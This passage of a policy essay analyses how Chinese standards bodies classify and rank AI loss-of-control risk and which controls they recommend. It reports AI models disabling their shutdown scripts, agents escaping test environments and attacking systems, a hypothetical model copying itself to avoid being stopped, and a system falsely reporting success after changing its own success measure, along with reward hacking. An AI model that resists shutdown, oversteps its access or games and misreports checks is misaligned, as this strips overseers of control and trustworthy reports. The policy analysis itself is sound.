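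Loss of control arguably belongs among the derivative risks because the harm would spread far beyond the AI's developer and customers, and no single company could deal with it. Recursive self-improvement also fits better there than among the endogenous risks, because it could outpace people even if every model worked as intended. But a developer who associates derivative risks with unemployment and water shortages may assume that loss of control, like them, is for governments to handle.

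Timing may explain the early placements better than either argument. In 2024 and 2025, TC260 was writing about a future danger, and a danger without examples is easier to list with changes in society than with faults an engineer can examine. This reason becomes weaker as examples appear. By September 2026, TC260 could cite reports of models that disabled their shutdown scripts, and it classified this behavior as endogenous.

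The division in version 3.0 makes the most sense if the three classes cover stages of one process. Suppose a bookkeeping model ignores an order to stop, which is an endogenous problem. The firm has connected the model to a cloud account, so the model rents more servers and copies itself to keep working. The firm now has an application problem because it gave the model too much access. If the copies spread until nobody can find them all, and begin to disrupt banks, society has a derivative problem.

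The developer could have prevented this at the beginning and the firm in the middle, but by the end, stopping it would take many governments. Listing loss of control under only one class, whichever it is, would hide some of these chances to prevent it. Not every case would go through all the stages. In Ma Xingjun's example, people could lose control without the model ever disobeying an order.

### Why CAICT ranked it below data leaks

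CAICT ranked loss of control medium-low in its report of 24 November 2025. AI Safety in China explains how CAICT weighed severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology for that ranking. CAICT's January 2026 report doesn't rank risks by priority.

| Priority | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Severe, likely and already present in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Fairly mild, but likely and involving mature technology | Data leaks from chatbots in some industries |
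| Medium-low | Extremely severe, but unlikely soon and involving immature technology | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence |
| Low | Limited in scope, or still experimental | New uses of AI at the proof-of-concept stage |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. CAICT ranked a chatbot that leaks data above a machine that escapes human control. *AI Safety in China* doesn't report a formula, but invented scores can show how such a ranking might come about.

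Suppose an analyst scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A data leak gets 2 for severity and 5 for likelihood, which makes 10. Loss of control gets 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood, which makes 5. The leak ranks first because the scale makes the worst disaster only two and a half times as bad as the leak. If the analyst instead judged loss of control to be a million times as bad as the leak and a thousand times less likely, its score would be a thousand times the leak's.

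The technology's immaturity lowers the ranking again, but it is probably also much of the reason CAICT considered loss of control unlikely to happen soon. CAICT may therefore have counted the same fact twice.

The ranking is easier to defend as advice on what to do first, because a bank can fix a leaking chatbot now but can do little about an AGI that doesn't exist. CAICT also said that loss of control called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation as AI becomes more capable.

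In the same report, CAICT classed this danger as a model-level risk. It divided "frontier risks" into resisting alignment and developing self-awareness. Two months earlier, TC260 had listed self-awareness as a derivative risk. CAICT's example of self-awareness was AI agents talking to each other in a non-human language. This is poor evidence, because fax machines also exchange sounds that people can't understand, and they aren't self-aware.

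### The warnings of 2026

Several events since then have made loss of control look less distant. The Straits Times mentions OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. These events show that waiting for signs of self-awareness would be a bad way to prepare, though they don't directly contradict CAICT's ranking, which was about AGI and self-awareness.

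Concordia AI found a similar pattern in its monitoring of advanced models. According to the headline of its report on the first quarter of 2026, as listed by AI Safety in China, safeguards against misuse were improving while "loss-of-control safety stagnates".

Political attention also grew. In November 2025, the World Internet Conference published its experts' warning about loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence, but the official summaries of its main sessions barely mentioned AI. AI Safety in China concluded that experts, not yet top leaders, were driving the discussion there. Eight months later, Xi Jinping said in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

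On 10 September 2026, AI Safety in China reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks and dangers from combining AI with biology. TC260 released version 3.0 four days later. A warning from the regulator matters more than one from a think tank, because the regulator can make binding rules. But officials can consider a danger serious while spending most of their time on more common ones, so the warning doesn't show how they rank loss of control against other risks.

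TC260's technical work suggests that this is roughly what happens. A week after version 2.0 came out, the committee published a guide to emergency response for AI incidents. AI Safety in China notes that the guide doesn't explicitly address frontier risks. TC260 also published a 90-page report on agents, which identifies 11 threats. The report is mainly about near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. It also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about losing control.

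Loss of control also competes for attention with other security concerns. On 13 September, the State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, warned in a government publication that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, naming Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. An attacker might keep full control of such a model while using it against a Chinese power station.

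CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as usually viewing AI as a powerful but governable technology. This view fits Xi's statement that AI should always remain under human control, since he presumably thinks it can. It also fits the Framework, in which promoting AI's development is the most important task but which also includes plans for AI escaping human control.

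Ma Xingjun takes a similar position. Ma considers talk of an AI apocalypse exaggerated and says AI is still essentially a tool, but worries that powerful agents could go out of control and harm society through cyberattacks. In Ma's own experiments on self-improving AI, a system sometimes reported that it had finished a task when it had instead changed the measure of success. Ma says researchers mostly solve the 9,999 cases in 10,000 that come up in normal use. Finding the remaining one could be extremely expensive and might earn a company very little, but Ma thinks it is worth doing because the consequences could be serious.

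## Does the class a risk is put in change what is done about it?

The class a risk is put in affects which technical measures TC260 recommends against it, but has much less effect on who is supposed to act. In version 1.0 of the Framework, the measures for the group that included loss of control hardly addressed it. TC260 gave loss of control more attention after moving it to the derivative class, while CAICT gave it fairly low priority despite treating it as a problem inside the model.

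### What each class received in 2024

TC260 arranged the technical measures in version 1.0 under the same headings as the risks, which makes the groups easy to compare.

| Class and group | Recommended technical measures |
|---|---|
| Endogenous: models and algorithms | Make results easier to explain; set secure development standards that remove flaws and bias |
| Endogenous: data | Obey rules on personal data and copyright; use accurate and varied data; leave out sensitive material on weapons |
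| Endogenous: AI systems | Disclose abilities and risks; label outputs; protect computing platforms; track flaws in supplies |
| Application: cyberspace | Prevent tampering with running models; control the output of sensitive data |
| Application: real world | Remove features open to abuse; trace the end use of a system |
| Application: cognition | Detect false outputs; prevent abusive profiling of users; improve detection of AI-made content |
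| Application: ethics | Filter data and check outputs for discrimination; equip systems in key sectors with emergency controls |

The ethical group included both discrimination and uncontrollable AI. Filtering data and checking outputs helps with discrimination. Emergency controls could help if an AI misbehaved in a power station, but TC260 recommended them only for systems in key sectors such as government and infrastructure. A model that copied itself out of its developer's laboratory might not be in use in any of those sectors yet. TC260 recommended nothing specific against self-replication, although a developer could limit the accounts a model can open and watch for large files leaving the network.

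The group's two measures address neither loss of control nor changing attitudes to work and family. TC260 seems to have had most to recommend where engineers and lawyers already had methods. The data group has six measures, several of which would be familiar to any company that handles personal information.

Some measures appear under a different class from the risk they address. TC260 listed help with making weapons as an application risk, but its advice to keep sensitive weapons material out of training data is in the endogenous section. It listed hallucination as an endogenous risk, but its advice to detect untruthful outputs is in the application section. In both cases, a company that read only the section matching its risk would miss useful advice.

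TC260 asked developers, service providers and users to all carry out the technical measures, whatever the class of risk. In a separate chapter, it divided the work by role and told developers to devise "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" to keep value and ethical risks controllable. Because uncontrollable AI was in the ethical group, this instruction could mean that developers should prevent it. But the same sentence starts with bias and the quality of training data, so the drafters may have been thinking mainly of bias.

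TC260 also advised users in key sectors to keep AI under human control and to be ready to switch quickly to manual or older methods after an accident. It wanted AI systems registered once their computing and reasoning capacities passed a threshold, which it didn't specify.

### Emergency stops and five grades in 2025

Version 2.0 contained measures to deal directly with loss of control. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A household circuit breaker cuts the current automatically when it passes a limit. An AI equivalent might suspend an agent that suddenly sent thousands of requests to outside computers. One-click control presumably means that an operator can stop the system with a single command.

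TC260 also added a principle that people should keep the final decision, with a system of human control at critical stages. Under this principle, a bank's agent could prepare a large transfer, but an employee would have to approve it.

Both kinds of stop work only if the model cannot interfere with them. TC260's examples in version 3.0 include models that changed or disabled the script meant to shut them down. A stop button that relies on such a model to comply is of little use, but one that cuts its network access from outside may still work. Whether the emergency measure works therefore depends partly on how the model behaves, which is an endogenous matter, and partly on who controls the surrounding equipment.

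The other main addition was TC260's five-level scale for grading risks by the setting in which people use an AI system, how intelligent the system is and how widely it is used. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 wants regulators in each sector to adapt the scale, so a health regulator and a transport regulator could make different demands of similar software.

A grade can matter more than a class because it determines how strict the measures should be. It also depends on how the regulator combines the factors. Suppose, with invented scores from 1 to 5, that a chatbot advising millions of farmers on fertiliser gets 2 for its setting, 2 for intelligence and 5 for scale. An agent that can break into computer networks, but that only a dozen engineers are testing, gets 1, 5 and 1. The averages are

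chatbot: (2 + 2 + 5) / 3 = 3

agent: (1 + 5 + 1) / 3 ≈ 2.3

Averaging the three scores ranks the chatbot higher, but both systems would get 5 if the regulator used the highest score instead. Averaging could understate the danger of an unreleased model, because two of the three factors describe a system's use. Some of the incidents that TC260 describes in version 3.0 happened during tests, when a model may have had no customers.

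In October 2026 the CAICT specialist Hu Naying, in *AI越界警示* (roughly, "a warning about AI crossing the line"), called for grading by a model's capability and potential harm instead. This would suit the agent in the laboratory better, but it would probably be harder to apply, because a regulator can count users more easily than it can measure what a model might do.

### What version 3.0 changes

TC260 keeps the three grading factors in version 3.0 and again promises to match measures to the grade. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told CCTV News that, under this approach, safety requirements should rise with a project's risk and can be relaxed when the risk is lower, regardless of the class of the risk.

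Each of the three classes now has its own section of technical countermeasures. In the Chinese text, the section on endogenous risks is about two pages long, the one on application risks three and the one on derivative risks one. This could mean that TC260 has less to offer against derivative risks, though the appendices on agents and trustworthy AI also bear on its treatment of loss of control.

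TC260 has also reorganised the guidelines on who does what. The 2024 version addressed developers, service providers, users in key sectors and ordinary users. The 2026 version is organised by stage, covering research and development, building and deployment, operation, and use. This helps when one company does several jobs, such as a bank that adapts a model, installs it and lets its own staff use it.

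According to CCTV News, companies are to build safety requirements into every step from a product's design to its withdrawal, while the government concentrates on rules, standards and monitoring. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a three-layer assessment system in which companies test themselves, outside bodies verify the results, and regulators review and make spot checks.

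A risk's class doesn't settle who must act on it, as the treatment of open-source models shows. Version 2.0's technical response was to strengthen assessment of how flaws spread from these models, a response Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. CCTV News reports that Version 3.0 specifies prohibited conduct in downloading and using open-source models. TC260 counts the removal of a model's safety rules as an endogenous risk, but the original developer can't supervise every copy, so the people who download the model must share the responsibility.

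### Which rules companies have to follow

The Framework is not binding, so its effect depends on the standards and regulations that follow. Concordia AI noted that the standards plans of early 2025 included frontier risks, at a time when the Framework still listed uncontrollable AI among ethical risks. That classification evidently didn't keep risks from the most advanced models out of the plans.

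The first rules to take effect dealt with more familiar problems. The safety standard for generative AI, in force since November 2025, covers training data and the content models produce. Sheehan and Singer explain that control of politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. In version 1.0, harmful content involves both classes, since it can come from bad training data or from a user's request.

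| Text | Status | Risks it mainly covers | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI safety standard | In force since November 2025 | Training data (endogenous) and harmful output (application) | Providers of generative AI services, including developers that offer their own |
| Standards on labelling AI content | In force | Fakes and confusion about what is real (application) | Companies that generate or distribute content |
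| Ban on AI partners for minors | Announced in 2026 | Emotional dependence (derivative in version 2.0) | Providers of AI companions |
| Standard for grading AI applications | A priority for 2026 | Potentially all classes | Sector regulators and the organisations they supervise |
| Standards on agents | Eight proposed in 2026 | Mainly application | Developers and organisations that deploy agents |

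A provider can satisfy rules about data and content without testing whether its model shuts down when ordered to. A content test would also miss a model that detects the test and behaves better during it. The texts in force therefore cover parts of the endogenous class, but not the part in which TC260 now includes deception and refusal to stop.

Legislation hasn't filled this gap. AI Safety in China found that a revision of China's cyberspace legislation mentioned AI without creating new binding obligations for developers. The newsletter treats this as part of a wider strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law.

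The grading standard could have a wider effect. In April 2026 TC260 included the classification and grading of "AI application security" in its priorities for the year, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The list also includes agents, safety guardrails and services that imitate human companionship. The word "application" again leaves it unclear how a dangerous model would be handled before anyone applies it.

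Standards on agents may deal more directly with control. AI Safety in China describes a TC260 report that proposes eight such standards, six of them as priorities for the next one or two years. They include standards for testing agents, connecting them and making them work together, but a general security framework will probably come first. A later standard could turn the report's proposed limits on autonomy into requirements.

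Classing a risk under application seems to bring in different people. In January 2026, TC260's secretariat released a draft guide to the secure application of AI. Its drafters included information centres serving the health and education ministries, two large state banks, Huawei and Alibaba. Hospitals, schools and banks can say a lot about where a chatbot should not be used, but they are less likely to know how to train a model that accepts shutdown.

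### Does a derivative label postpone the problem?

Grouping loss of control with unemployment and water shortages could suggest that it is a problem for ministries to deal with later. Some of the record supports this worry. Version 1.0 had no specific measure against self-replication, version 2.0 reserved its emergency stops for extreme situations, and the standards in force concentrate on data and content. AI Safety in China also lists Concordia AI's finding that loss-of-control safety was stagnating in early 2026.

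However, the order of events doesn't fit the claim well. The nearly empty list of measures in version 1.0 belonged to the application class, because TC260 had no derivative class yet. TC260 added the circuit breakers and the principle of human decision in the same version in which it moved the takeover scenario to the derivative class. If the new label weakened TC260's interest in the danger, something else outweighed that effect.

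CAICT treated loss of control as a problem inside the model, but AI Safety in China reports that CAICT gave it medium-low priority, so classing the risk as endogenous didn't make it urgent. CAICT was ranking a kind of AI that is still far off, though, so its judgement may not apply to an agent that ignores a stop command today.

Emotional dependence is a better test of whether action on derivative risks has to wait. TC260 added it to the Framework as a derivative risk in September 2025, and China announced its ban on AI partners for minors the following year. The ban probably owes more to concern about children than to the Framework, and an age-based ban is easier to write than a test for hidden goals. But officials can act quickly on a risk in this class and put the duty on companies.

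None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the label. Models became more capable between versions, the documents grew longer, and officials had new incidents to worry about. Concordia AI's finding concerns the models' safety and doesn't explain why it stagnated. A clearer test would compare two similar dangers that TC260 put in different classes at the same time, or use minutes showing how the drafters chose the measures.

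The claim that developers escape responsibility is also too strong, since TC260 gave them work on alignment in 2024. How much responsibility they have is less clear. Version 3.0 moved deception and refusal to stop back into the endogenous class, but this did not by itself settle developers' obligations. Six weeks later, Hu was still asking for clear responsibility for high-risk training and testing.

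### Controls that work across the classes

Hu's article also supports the opposite view, that the class a risk is put in makes little difference to what is done about it. In CAICT's tests, some advanced models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under particular conditions. Hu attributes such behaviour to the model, the task and the environment together. A model may give too much weight to finishing its task, a tester may leave a network connection open, and monitoring may miss one strange action among thousands of normal ones.

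The recommended controls follow from this. Hu wants developers to train models to recognise the limits of their authority and stop there, but also to add protection that works independently of the model. Telling a model not to use the internet does not replace disconnecting the network. A human should have to confirm operations involving money, important data or production machinery, and operators should be able to halt a task and withdraw the agent's permissions.

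The bookkeeping model in the earlier example ignores an order to stop, rents more servers and copies itself. If an accountant had to approve every new payment, the model couldn't rent the servers with the firm's money, and the accountant wouldn't need to know which class the risk was in to refuse. The same control would limit an endogenous fault, correct the firm's mistake in granting too much access and reduce the chance of wider harm.

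Still, some controls are available only to certain organizations. A firm that uses another company's model can restrict its permissions but usually can't retrain it to accept shutdown. Requiring human approval for payments does nothing about unemployment caused by software that works correctly. A company with a limited budget may also buy only the protections listed under its own heading, so a poor classification could leave it without a control it needs, even if the document lists that control elsewhere.

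Putting a risk in an official class doesn't guarantee that it is tested for either. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's centre for data and technical support, told CCTV News that China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Version 3.0 treats all of these as endogenous problems. Data poisoning and back doors had been in that class since 2024, but two years in the class for which developers are most obviously responsible had not led to adequate routine tests.

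Hu recommends independent tests of highly autonomous models before release and again after a major update, a new connection to tools or an increase in permissions. Changes in what a system can do therefore determine when it is retested. A model that passed its first test as a chatbot would need another when a company gave it access to a bank account, even if every entry in the Framework stayed in the same class.

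Evidence from companies would help answer this question more than further comparison of official documents. A brief from AI Safety in China on 15 October 2026 mentions DeepSeek's work to reduce reward hacking by agents. TC260 had listed gaming a test as an example of an endogenous risk only a month earlier, so the listing probably had little to do with DeepSeek's work. DeepSeek also has a commercial reason to reduce reward hacking, since customers have little use for a coding agent that fakes its test results.
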